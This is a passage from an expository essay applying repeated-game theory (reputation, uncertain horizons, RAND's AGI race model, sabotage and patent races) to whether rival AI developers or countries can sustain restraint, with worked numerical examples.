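A player would follow tit-for-tat to the end only if it valued matching its rival's last move for its own sake, which round-by-round payoffs cannot represent. Kreps and colleagues therefore built a second version with a more ordinary doubt, in which each player puts a small probability on the other preferring joint cooperation to defecting alone. In the running example, such a rival would have the payoffs of a trust dilemma, valuing racing alone at less than 3 points, perhaps because it fears an accident.

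In one equilibrium of this game, both players hold back until the last few rounds. If either races before then, the other concludes that the racer has the ordinary payoffs, and both race from then on.

Each side must have some doubt about the other's payoffs. If everyone knows that B has the ordinary payoffs, everyone knows that B will race in the last round. Even if A likes joint restraint, it can then get only 1 point for racing or 0 for restraining alone, so it races too, and cooperation unravels as before.

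Kreps and colleagues give more weight to another limit, which is that doubt about the rival's payoffs makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Some equilibria have no lasting restraint because, as in any trust dilemma, each side restrains itself only if it expects the other to. If the doubt is instead about whether the rival plays tit-for-tat, every sequential equilibrium of a long race consists mostly of restraint.

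This version seems closer to what rival laboratories might wonder about each other. It is also the weaker of the two, because both laboratories must fear an accident and have some confidence that the other will act on that fear.

### Does the result depend on the choice of committed type?

The guarantee in the tit-for-tat version holds because B thinks its rival might be committed to tit-for-tat in particular. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that varying the committed type's rule, even when that type is arbitrarily unlikely, can support almost any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could secure alone. Patient players can reach these same payoffs in a game with no end.

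In the running example, that covers any feasible pair of average payoffs that are both above 1. Suppose each developer has a slight suspicion that the other may be committed to a pattern in which A races every fourth round and B always restrains, and would race in every later round if the pattern were broken. In a long race, selfish developers can then follow the pattern for most of the time. A averages 3.5 points a round and B averages 2.25, which B accepts because it would otherwise average 1. Other suspicions, just as slight, could leave both developers barely better off than if they had raced throughout.

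Some suspicions have no effect. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, note that types that always cooperate or always defect leave the behavior of selfish players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as it was. Neither type rewards a rival for restraint. (Types that never stop racing do play a part in Fudenberg and Koh's models of races that can end in disaster for everyone.)

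Fudenberg and Maskin replied to their own objection that one can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking how plausible the committed type behind it is. Tit-for-tat is a plausible type because it is simple and, as Kreps and colleagues point out, it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament of strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. A rival that races every fourth round and expects no response is less plausible. Experiments can test whether real players reason this way, and Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

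The closest thing to tit-for-tat among AI developers is the conditional pause that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favor. But a selfish developer also has good reason to say this, so these statements alone should not raise a rival's estimate of q by much.

A stronger reply exists for a different kind of game, in which one long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each care only about the present. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, use the example of a firm that chooses between high and low effort, while each new customer decides whether to trust it with a customized order. Suppose customers assign a small probability to the firm being committed to high effort. Each time a customer expects low effort and sees high effort, that probability rises by a definite amount, so only a limited number of these surprises can occur before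 customers trust the firm. A patient firm can therefore count on nearly the payoff it would get if it could publicly commit itself, almost regardless of what other types customers consider possible.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved this result in 1989. According to *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020), they saw it as a way to select among the many equilibria of a repeated game. In entry-deterrence games, such as Selten's chain store game, it selects the equilibria in which the store does best.

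The result does not carry over to two developers who both plan ahead. Weinstein and Yildiz point out that a player facing short-sighted opponents in a prisoner's dilemma does best by committing to always defect, and a reputation for racing does not restore cooperation. The objection therefore still applies to a race between two lasting rivals, and the case for restraint has to depend on which types are plausible.

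Weinstein and Yildiz answer a related complaint, that the model needs irrational players. For any committed type, they construct a "twin" that maximizes an ordinary sum of round-by-round payoffs but is unsure what those payoffs are. Given its beliefs, the twin's only reasonable plan is to follow the committed type's rule. A selfish rival faces the same problem as before, so the equilibria are the same and just as sensitive to the choice of types.

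The construction requires the possible payoffs to vary widely. If it is common knowledge that they are all close to those of a prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in every round, however long the game. The construction also requires that the players not know their own payoffs. That assumption would be strange for two shops setting prices, but it is less strange for rivals racing to build a technology whose dangers nobody has measured.

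### What a reputation is worth in the decisive round

A reputation is valuable only while someone's later behavior depends on it. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that Selten's chain store therefore gains nothing by looking tough.

The doubt in the 1982 model makes reputation valuable in the early rounds, but a decisive prize may depend on the last round. In the earlier example of a last round with a prize, a lone racer got 80 points, two restrainers got 53 each and two racers got 51 each. Even if B is certain that A will restrain, B races in that round because it gets 80 points instead of 53, so no reputation, however good, can protect A there.

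The prize does change the next-to-last round. If A plays tit-for-tat, B's restraint in that round keeps A restrained in the last one, where B can race alone for the prize. B then gets 3 + 80 points, compared with 5 + 51 if it races in both rounds. The prize raises the advantage of restraint from 2 points to 27, while B still loses 1 point by restraining if A is selfish. B therefore restrains in the next-to-last round if it believes the probability that A is committed is above 1 in 28, or about 3.6%. Without the prize, that probability had to be above one third.

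A prize that depends only on the last round can thus prolong restraint until just before the decisive moment, because B is keeping A's trust in order to exploit it once. This restraint has some value if the slower rounds produce safety testing that carries over, but very little if most of the danger comes from a rushed final system.

Reputation can matter even in the decisive round if racing does enough damage to both sides. When the shared damage c is 40, B prefers to restrain if it thinks the probability that A will restrain is at least two thirds. But even a hundred rounds of restraint won't show B whether A is committed if a selfish A would have restrained in all of them too. B learns more from restraint in rounds when a selfish developer would have been tempted to race, and those rounds come mostly near the end.

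If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt that the prize is decisive, the winner will need others to trust it again, so a developer that breaks away at the last moment risks its reputation.

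## Repeated games whose last round is random or not commonly known

In the 1982 model, the developers know when the race will end but are unsure about each other. Uncertainty about when the race will end can sustain restraint even if everyone knows that both developers are selfish, though only some kinds of uncertainty have this effect. In the games below, nobody wins a prize when the game ends.

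### A constant chance of another round

Suppose the race continues after each round with a constant probability p. The expected number of further rounds is p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). Against grim trigger, as before, a developer that races first gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in every further round. Restraint therefore holds if the expected number of further rounds is at least one, which requires p to be at least 0.5.

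The totals give the same answer. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − p) points, and racing now is worth 5 + p/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 points and racing 14. At p = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and racing about 5.7, so racing is better. With other payoffs, the threshold for p is the temptation minus the reward, divided by the temptation minus the punishment.

The threat behind this restraint is credible for the same reason as in the race with two possible endings, so the strategies are a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A harsher threat would not lower the threshold, because a developer can always secure 1 point a round by racing.

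Impatience raises the threshold for p. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, treating p as the chance of another round or as a discount on later payoffs makes little mathematical difference. If a developer values each round's points at 90% of the previous round's, the chance of another round must be at least 0.56.

Slow detection raises the minimum p much more. If the victim needs k rounds to notice a breach, the cheater gains 2 points in each of those rounds before its losses begin. The condition then becomes pᵏ ≥ 0.5, which means the race must have at least an even chance of lasting until retaliation starts. If rounds are months and detection takes a year, p must be at least 0.944, so the race can have at most a 5.6% chance of ending in any month.

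Even without delay, 0.5 is only a minimum, because constant racing is also an equilibrium at every value of p. Suppose B thinks that A either follows grim trigger or races throughout. At p = 0.5, B gains nothing by restraining first even if A follows grim trigger, so any doubt about A makes racing the better choice. At p = 0.6, B will restrain first only if it thinks the probability that A follows grim trigger is at least one in two. At p = 0.9, a probability of one in 17 is enough.

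When p is below 0.5, the developers can't sustain joint restraint, but they may be able to take turns racing alone. The one that restrains gets 0 instead of 1 now and gains 4 points in the next round if there is one, so taking turns works for any p of at least 0.25. It is a poor substitute for joint restraint, since each developer averages about 2.5 points a round over a long race and one of them is always racing.

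### A latest possible round

A random last round does not sustain restraint if both developers know a round that the race cannot outlast. Suppose p is 0.9 after each of the first 99 rounds, but the race always stops after round 100 if it gets that far. The developers don't know which round will be the last, but they know that no round can follow round 100, so both would race if they reached it. They would also race in round 99, because they would know that nothing they did then could affect round 100. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one, as it does when the length is fixed.

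The Stanford entry traces this observation to Gregory Kavka in 1983. Carroll (1987) stated it more mathematically in *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma* and used it to question how much the cooperative equilibria of infinitely repeated games matter for finite games of indefinite length.

The conclusion is strange because the race has only about a 1 in 34,000 chance of reaching the decisive round, round 100. At the start, the expected gain from planning to cheat in that round is 2 points times that probability, far too little for any real organization to notice. But a perfectly rational player does take it into account, and in the proof that is enough to unravel cooperation in every earlier round.

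### A continuation probability that falls

Unraveling can also start when a game has no latest possible round. Becker and Cudd (1990), in *Indefinitely repeated games*, replied to Carroll with a probabilistic model of such games. According to the Stanford entry, they noticed that unraveling can start if the continuation probability becomes small and stays small from a date the players can work out in advance.

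Suppose the probability p of another round is 0.9 after round one and falls by 0.1 each round until it reaches 0.1, where it stays. Another round is always possible, so the race has no latest possible round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of another round** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Further rounds expected** | 2.66 | 1.96 | 1.44 | 1.06 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

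In each of the first four rounds, the developers expect more than one further round. Someone applying the earlier rule carelessly would conclude that they can restrain themselves throughout those rounds.

In round eight, a developer that restrains loses at least 1 point. In return, it can gain at most 4 points in each further round, by racing alone for 5 points instead of racing jointly for 1. With 0.22 further rounds expected, the expected gain is at most 0.89 points, which is less than the loss. So both developers race in round eight and in every later round, whatever has happened before. Knowing this, they also race in round seven, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to round one. At the start they expect 2.66 further rounds, but they would race in all of them anyway, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter them.

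If p stopped falling at 0.6, grim trigger would sustain restraint in every round, even though the developers would expect 2.88 further rounds at the start, hardly more than before. Restraint depends on whether the chance of another round stays high enough in distant rounds, including those the developers will probably never reach.

With these payoffs, the probability must stay below 0.2 for this argument alone to show that unraveling begins. If the probability settled at 0.4, joint restraint would fail from then on, but the developers could still take turns and would still have something to lose.

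How far the probability of another round, p, must fall before restraint becomes impossible depends on the payoffs. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which p starts close to 1 and falls toward one half without ever reaching it. Each player gets 2 points if both show restraint and nothing if both race, while a lone restrainer loses 3. If a lone racer gets 5, restraint requires a p of at least 0.6. Because p eventually drops below that level for good, the players race from the start, however slowly it falls. If a lone racer gets 4, the threshold is 0.5, p always stays above it, and restraint is possible. Benoît and Krishna conclude that knowing whether a game is finite or infinite is of limited use in predicting whether players can cooperate.

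### Probabilities that shrink toward zero

In a race with two speeds, a continuation probability that shrinks toward zero always leads to unraveling. A player who restrains always gives up at least 1 point, while the expected value of later rounds keeps falling until it can't make up for that loss. Benoît and Krishna show the same for any stage game with a finite number of actions and a single equilibrium.

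The outcome can be different if players choose their actions on a continuous scale, as developers do when they decide exactly how fast to go. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for such players to do anything other than repeat the single-round equilibrium. Benoît and Krishna state it as a limit on how fast the probabilities fall. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the continuation probabilities, the sum

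½ ln p₁ + ¼ ln p₂ + ⅛ ln p₃ + …

must not run off to minus infinity. The theorem also requires smooth payoffs and a single-round equilibrium that leaves both players worse off than they could be.

This condition allows the probabilities to fall very quickly. If each is a tenth of the one before (0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on), the sum is finite and some restraint survives. If each is the square of the one before (0.1, 0.01, 0.0001, 0.00000001 and so on), every term in the sum is about −1.15, so the sum is infinite and restraint fails. A known last round also violates the condition, because it makes one probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

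Small amounts of restraint survive because cheating on them gains a developer very little. Suppose both developers go slower than the single-round equilibrium by a small amount x. To a first approximation, each benefits in proportion to x, while the gain from cheating is proportional to x². In the simplest case, with both constants of proportionality equal to 1, a developer will hold back by x in this round if x² is no more than p times the restraint it expects in the next. If it expects restraint of 0.0001 in the next round and p is 0.01, the product is 0.000001, which supports restraint of 0.001 in this round. Restraint can therefore be ten times larger in this round than in the next, even though the game will probably end before then. Each step back takes a square root, which produces the halving weights in the sum.

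Restraint of 0.001 is worth almost nothing, but it gives the players something to lose at the end. Benoît and Krishna put a long run of ordinary rounds before a slowly declining tail of this kind. They proved that patient players can then come close to any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could secure alone.

This seems unlikely to help in a real race, because the developers would have to measure each other's speed very precisely and punish departures that are tiny fractions of normal activity. If a developer can only tell whether its rival is moving fast or slow, the race is much closer to the two-speed game.

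### A finite length that the players do not share

In the examples so far, both developers have the same information about when the race ends. If their information differs, the unraveling argument can fail to start even when each developer knows that the race is finite and almost exactly how long it will last.

In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), each of two players receives a number. One number is the true length of the game and the other is five less, and neither player knows which one they have. If A receives 20, the game lasts 20 or 25 rounds, so A knows it will be over by round 25. But if it lasts 25 rounds, B has received 25 and thinks it might last 30. If it did last 30 rounds, A would have received 30 and would think 35 possible. As long as nobody knows a largest possible number, this chain never ends, and no limit on the length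 is common knowledge. Joint cooperation until the next-to-last round and constant defection are both subgame-perfect equilibrium outcomes.

Neyman (1999) proved in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages is not Commonly Known* that even an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. More generally, subgame-perfect equilibria can then approximate any feasible stage-game outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

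Neyman made "small" precise with three conditions on the length T:

1. The players always know T to within K rounds.
2. With probability 1 − ε, they know T exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to order εT, meaning that it runs εT levels deep and not without limit, as common knowledge does.
3. The deviation of T from its average, which is finite, is exponentially small.

Suppose a race lasts 1,000 rounds and ε is 1%. With 99% probability, both developers know the exact length, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for ten levels. But the unraveling proof needs another level of knowledge for each round it goes back from the end, so ten levels take it back only about ten rounds. It would need a thousand levels to reach the start.

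An earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, assumes that the players know the game's length to within one round. Its result covers Nash equilibria, which may rely on threats nobody would carry out, while the 1999 theorem covers subgame-perfect equilibria.

Neyman's result shows that cooperation is possible, but not that players will achieve it. Doubt about the game's length therefore gives a weaker guarantee of cooperation than doubt about whether the rival plays tit-for-tat, which in the 1982 model makes every equilibrium include a long period of restraint.

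*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) describes two partners who each choose every period whether to work or shirk. Working lowers the worker's own payoff by P and raises the other partner's by a larger amount, R. Each partner privately knows when she will leave, and the partnership ends when the first one leaves, so each knows a date by which it must end.

If the two exit dates are independent, the partners can cooperate until the last period. A partner who will leave after tomorrow will shirk tomorrow, but her colleague probably has a later date and expects to go on cooperating. By working today, she gets her colleague to work tomorrow. This is worthwhile if the chance that neither partner leaves in a given period is at least P/R, the same condition as if the partners did not know their own exit dates. If working lowers a partner's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's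 by 2, that chance must be at least one half.

Cooperation becomes harder if the probability α that the partners share the same exit date is high. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, simple grim trigger fails once α reaches one third, because a partner near her own exit then thinks her colleague is too likely to shirk soon as well. Salmi proves that the partners can then follow another equilibrium, in which they start to shirk with some probability as their exit dates approach, so that continued work becomes evidence of a later date. For any α below 1, the partners come close to full cooperation on average if the relationship is likely to last long enough.

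Salmi obtains a similar result for a firm heading for bankruptcy, in which each worker independently learns the closing date with probability α. Cooperation can survive even if α is 99%. She concludes that managers will damage teamwork less by telling workers the date privately than by announcing it publicly. Salmi notes that the result would probably fail if the players became increasingly certain over time that they shared the same date.

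Rival developers are in the bankrupt firm's position if each has private reasons to expect the contest to stop at some point and can't be sure the other has seen them too. This doesn't apply if both have signed an agreement that states the end date.

### Does every real rivalry have an upper bound?

A common objection to models of indefinite play is that no game lasts forever. In *How do we really escape prisoners dilemmas*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant insists that if there is "some upper bound on the number of iterations," both players must always defect in equilibrium, even if neither knows which round is the last.

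The Stanford entry illustrates the objection with a shopkeeper called Jones and his customer Smith. Jones can't make more than one sale a second and won't live for a thousand years, so the two will never do business more than a trillion times. Backward induction from that limit implies that they should cheat each other today.

The objector needs a single bound that is common knowledge. It isn't enough for each player to know a bound, because both players know one in the game with two numbers, and cooperation is still an equilibrium there. The players don't have to agree on the tightest bound. If A privately expects the race to end by round 10 and B by round 20, but it is common knowledge that the race can't outlast round 50, the argument starts at round 50 and applies to both players.

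The proof also requires the players to keep believing in the bound as they approach it. It assumes that Smith and Jones, in their trillionth transaction, would still be certain it was the last. But two people who had traded for a thousand years would have excellent reason to doubt their earlier beliefs about human lifespans. Pettit and Sugden's objection to the assumption of rationality has the same form.

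Becker and Cudd's version needs no bound, but the Stanford entry finds its assumptions even less plausible, because Smith and Jones would each have to compute the precise day on which further dealings became too unlikely to matter, and believe that the other had done so too. This somewhat overstates the requirement, since any later day would work just as well if it were common knowledge that the chance of further dealings was negligible from then on. Common knowledge about such a distant date is still a strong assumption.

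The argument also requires certainty about the rival at every step, and a player who lacks that certainty has little reason to care about a remote bound. In the race with p = 0.9 that can't outlast round 100, suppose again that B thinks A either follows grim trigger or races throughout. Restraining first is better for B than racing from the start if B gives grim trigger a probability of at least about 6%, which is almost the same threshold as in a race with no bound. If the race can't outlast round 3, the threshold rises to 25%.

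## RAND's model of a race in which AGI may arrive in any round

Abraham and colleagues model a race that ends in a random round, with a prize for the winner. The players are two identical countries, such as the United States and China, that decide how fast their companies develop AGI. A country can always go faster by spending less on reducing risk. The countries choose their pace only once in the first version of the model, and in every round until AGI arrives in the second.

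### A single choice

In the one-shot game, exactly one country develops AGI. As before, the winner receives A and the loser receives B, and a country that restrains itself while the other races wins with probability x, which is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If either country races, both bear a cost c when AGI arrives. The cost represents dangers such as new weapons of mass destruction, uncontrollable AI, or a war between great powers.

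The table shows the first country's expected payoffs. M is the average of A and B, and G = (0.5 − x)(A − B) is what a country can expect to gain by going faster than its rival.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | M | M − G − c |
| **Race** | M + G − c | M − c |

If the rival races, the country loses c either way, so racing is better by G. If the rival shows restraint, the country gains G by racing but loses c. If G is larger than c, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. If c is larger, it is a coordination game, the trust dilemma described in earlier sections.

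M appears in every cell, so only the gap between first and second place affects the choice.

As in the earlier race with shared damage, restraint in the coordination game requires some trust. Here a country will restrain only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above G/c. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, or ways for each country to show the other that it is keeping to the slower pace.

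### Payoffs along the way

In the repeated game, AGI arrives in each round with probability 1 − p. If it does, the game ends with the payoffs above, based on what the countries did in that round. Otherwise, the countries collect interim payoffs from ordinary AI progress and play again. Each country gets C if both restrain and D if both race. If only one races, it gets F and the other gets E.

Suppose first that each country picks one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives, whatever the rival does. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium if

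(1 − p)(G − c) < p(C − F).

Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the interim payoffs then matter more. That holds only if the interim payoffs favor restraint, with C above F. In the running example C is 3 and F is 5, so racing alone yields more in every interim round. If G is also larger than c, the condition for restraint fails at every value of p. If c is larger than G, a lower arrival probability makes restraint harder to sustain. With G at 25 and c at 35, restraint holds only if that probability is above one in six. Below that, the expected wait is long enough for a lone racer's extra 2 points per round to outweigh the advantage of c over G.

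A country in a prisoner's dilemma of this kind will therefore restrain itself only if its rival can respond to a breach.

### The condition for grim trigger

If both countries follow grim trigger, a single breach leads both to race until AGI arrives. A country considering a breach can compare its expected total payoff from breaching with that from continuing to cooperate.

| | Restrain throughout | Race now, after which both race |
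|---|---|---|
| **Share of the prize** | M | M + (1 − p)G |
| **Shared cost** | 0 | −c |
| **Interim payoffs** | C × p/(1 − p) | pF + D × p²/(1 − p) |

The cheater has better odds than its rival for only one round, so it gains G only if AGI arrives in that round, which has probability 1 − p. But it loses c with certainty. After the breach, somebody is racing in every round, so AGI will be of the riskier kind whenever it comes.

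Subtracting one total from the other gives the condition for restraint:

(p/(1 − p))(C − D) − p(F − D) + c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

The first term on the left is what the country would lose if both raced in every interim round instead of restraining. The second term corrects for the round of the breach, in which the cheater gets F rather than D. The right side is the cheater's improved chance at the prize. E doesn't appear, because a cheater never restrains alone. The threat behind the condition is credible if racing is the best reply to racing, as it is in the running example.

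If AGI is certain to arrive in the current round, p is zero and the condition becomes c > G, as in the one-shot game. As p approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, provided C is larger than D. Restraint is therefore possible with any finite prize if the prize is unlikely enough to arrive soon.

### How likely can AGI be before restraint fails?

Take the running payoffs for the interim rounds (C = 3, D = 1, E = 0 and F = 5), with x at 0.25 and c at 5. These numbers are illustrative, and Abraham and colleagues do not estimate real ones. The condition becomes

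2p/(1 − p) − 4p + 5 > 0.25(1 − p)(A − B).

At an arrival probability of 10%, the left side is 18 − 3.6 + 5 = 19.4. If A − B is 100, the right side is 2.5 and restraint holds easily. If A − B is 1,000, the right side is 25 and restraint fails.

If a is the arrival probability, the condition for a gap of 100 simplifies to 21a² + a < 2, which holds for a below 2/7, or about 28.6%. For a gap of 1,000, it becomes 246a² + a < 2, which holds for a below about 8.8%.

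| Gap between first and second (A − B) | Highest arrival probability per round | Expected rounds until AGI at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.6% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 11.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.8% | 35.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.9% | 112 |

A prize ten times as large lowers the limit only to about a third. If the arrival probability halves, the cheater is half as likely to win the prize in its one good round and stands to lose about twice as many later rounds. Because these effects multiply, the limit is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the prize.

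The length of a round determines what the percentages mean in calendar time. A round is best understood as the time a country needs to notice a breach and respond. If that takes a year, restraint with a gap of 1,000 requires an expected wait for AGI of more than eleven years. If it takes a month and the interim payoffs per round stay the same, an expected wait of just under a year is enough.

All these limits are maximums, because joint racing is again an equilibrium at every arrival probability.

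### Changing the assumptions

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that several assumptions behind the 28.6% and 8.8% figures are simplifications. The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time and gives the new limit on the arrival probability. The changes and new limits are illustrations built on their model, not results from it.

| Change | Gap of 100 | Gap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 28.6% | 8.8% |
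| Any racing doubles the arrival probability | 23.2% | 7.0% |
| The first country to race keeps its better odds until AGI arrives | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| The victim of a breach responds after four rounds, not one | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| Payoffs lose 10% of their value with each round of delay | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Both countries get AGI together half the time | 43.0% | 12.4% |
| A third country races whatever the other two do | 19.7% | 7.9% |
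| The shared cost grows in proportion to the prize | 28.6% | 21.6% |

**The model assumes that racing does not bring AGI nearer.** If racing does make AGI more likely to arrive, a cheater has a better chance of winning during its one round of advantage. The limits in the table's second row refer to the arrival probability while both countries show restraint, and they are lower than under the model's assumption.

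In that row, AGI is twice as likely to arrive in a given round while countries are racing than under joint restraint. Stated as arrival probabilities during a race, the limits are 46.5% and 14.1%. These are well above the original 28.6% and 8.8% because slowing down in this version delays the end of the game, so a country that starts racing has more rounds of joint restraint to lose. A forecast made during a race therefore overstates how near AGI would be under an agreement to go slowly. How much this helps sustain restraint depends on how much a slower pace would delay AGI, and the doubling used here is only a guess.

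Restraint depends most on the assumption that leads do not accumulate. A country that raced alone for ten rounds has no better odds in the eleventh than a rival that starts racing then, so retaliation ends the cheater's advantage at once. If the cheater keeps a 75% chance of winning until the end, it gains the full 25 or 250 points from a single breach, however distant AGI is. Making the prize ten times larger then lowers the limit to about a tenth, and with a gap of 1,000 the limit is below 1%.

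Real leads probably fall between these extremes. A rival can copy published methods or hire away researchers, but computing capacity and private data may keep a leader ahead for longer.

**A breach is visible after one round.** Slower detection would weaken retaliation, as it did in the race without a prize. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a later RAND paper by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, adds an option to cheat in secret. Countries first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then choose in each period whether to comply, race openly or race covertly. A government that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying. Whether restraint is feasible therefore depends on the country that finds transparency more burdensome.

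Sytsma and Moon also find that the shared risk of catastrophe partly deters a state from cheating, which is the role of c above. This risk doesn't deter a state that cheats purely to come first, so detection is still needed.

**The model gives later payoffs the same weight as present ones.** Abraham and colleagues discount the benefits that flow from AGI after it arrives, but not for the wait before it. Impatience makes a breach more attractive because the extra chance at the prize comes now and the punishment comes later. This effect is stronger if racing also makes AGI arrive sooner. In the original model, the average prize M is the same under both plans and drops out of the comparison. If racing speeds up AGI's arrival, an impatient country gains from receiving M sooner, even if it has no wish to beat anyone.

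RAND's model assumes that exactly one country wins. This exaggerates the temptation to go faster if both countries might reach AGI at nearly the same time, since speed then gains less. A study of China and AGI by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) considers the choices governments would face in phases that run from neither country having AGI to both having it. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast episode, Karl Mueller warns against assuming that the competition must end with a single state dominating the world, partly because this distracts governments from stabilizing the race. AGI might also never arrive, which would leave more rounds to punish a breach and make restraint easier.

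Other competitors have the opposite effect. If a third country races regardless, the riskier kind of AGI will come anyway, so c no longer deters the first two. The table's figures for this case are optimistic because they leave the first two countries' odds unchanged, although each could also lose to the third.

**The model assumes the danger stays the same as the prize grows.** Raising the gap from 100 to 1,000 while c stays at 5 assumes that a far more powerful AGI is no more dangerous to build in a hurry. Katzke and Futerman dispute this, arguing that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence seem worth winning also make it extremely dangerous, since a technology that promises a decisive military advantage raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the system. If c rises from 5 to 50 along with the prize, the limit for the larger gap is 21.6%. With x at 0.25,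 the one-shot game is a coordination game whenever c is more than a quarter of the gap, however large the prize.

### When AGI comes to seem near

The arrival probability is constant in the model. If both countries instead foresee it rising, restraint can fail well before the rise. Suppose the gap is 100 and both countries know that the arrival probability will be 10% for nine rounds and 40% from round ten on. At 40%, the threat of joint racing is too weak to sustain restraint, so both race from round ten whatever happened earlier. Restraint then unravels back to round one, as it did in the earlier race with a falling chance of another round.

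Sytsma and Moon reach a similar conclusion about verification. As rivals come to believe AGI is near, less time remains to punish a cheater, so detecting a breach does less to deter cheating. They suggest that only measures tied to what happens after AGI may still work at that point. They advise states to develop these measures early, while ordinary punishment can still back them up.

In the example, such a measure could be a penalty on the first country to race, imposed after AGI arrives. This has the same effect on that country's decision as a higher c. With a gap of 100, a penalty of 20 points brings the sum of c and the penalty to 25, equal to G, and restraint then survives at any arrival probability below 100%. With a gap of 1,000, the penalty would have to be 245 points. But someone must be able to impose the penalty on a country that has just won AGI, which would be impossible if the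 prize were truly decisive.

### Why repetition makes matters worse in Root's model

Repetition has the opposite effect in a later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), which also models a contest between the United States and China. Root begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. He finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of the technology to others.

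Both models include shared danger, which makes cooperation possible. They differ in what a country can do to its rival. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the worst it can do is go faster. The victim can always respond, so each extra round is another chance to punish a cheater.

An attack can remove that ability. Suppose one strike could permanently cripple a rival's program. The attacker would then collect 5 points in each interim round instead of 3 and would be certain to win AGI. With a gap of 100 and c at 5, the strike is worth 63 points when the arrival probability is 10%, before subtracting any points the attacker loses by carrying it out. When the probability is 5%, it is worth 83 points, because the attacker enjoys its advantage for longer. A longer horizon therefore makes aggression more attractive, which reverses its effect under grim trigger.

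Wonder weapons weaken restraint even without such a strike, because they let a country that is ahead hurt its rival before AGI arrives. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, F rises and E falls. With a gap of 100, if F rises from 5 to 15 and E falls from 0 to −10, the highest arrival probability at which restraint can last drops from 28.6% to 15.7%.

However, sabotage can sometimes support restraint. If each country can keep damaging the other's program but neither can destroy it, mutual sabotage is a harsher punishment than joint racing. If a breach leads to mutual sabotage that gives each country −1 point in every interim round instead of 1, the limit rises from 28.6% to 34.6%. The threat is credible if sabotage is each country's best reply to sabotage, as it is in Root's one-shot game. Repetition could therefore help even in a contest with sabotage, provided the victim can recover and retaliate.

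Whether governments would attack at all is partly an empirical question, and RAND researchers have started to explore it with a game called Breakwater. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes the game, which is meant to show when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival and how their beliefs about AI timelines affect that choice.

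## Race models with a finish line, from patents to AI

In the RAND model, racing does not bring AGI nearer, but in a race with a finish line, the players' speed determines how many rounds are left. Economists who studied patent races in the 1980s found that a valuable prize can start such a race but can also end it, because a player who expects to lose has no reason to keep spending money to compete.

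### Solving a race from the finish line back

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied two players competing for a single prize, which goes to whoever reaches the finish line first. The textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* gives a simplified version that can be solved by hand.

The developers take turns. On each turn, a developer can spend no points and stand still, spend 1 point to take one step, or spend 4 points to take two steps. Taking two steps at once uses more points per step, so a developer without a rival would take one step at a time. The winner gets a prize worth, say, 6.5 points, and the loser gets nothing. Neither gets back the points it spent. If both stand still on successive turns, the race ends without a winner.

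The table shows who wins from each pair of starting positions. "First" means that whoever moves first wins.

| | A has 1 step left | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B has 1 step left** | First | First | B | B | B | B |
| **2** | First | First | B | B | B | B |
| **3** | A | A | First | First | B | B |
| **4** | A | A | First | First | B | B |
| **5** | A | A | A | A | First | B |
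| **6** | A | A | A | A | A | First |

Backward induction fills in the table from the top left corner.

1. If both developers are at most two steps away, whoever moves next finishes at once. Even two steps cost less than the prize is worth.
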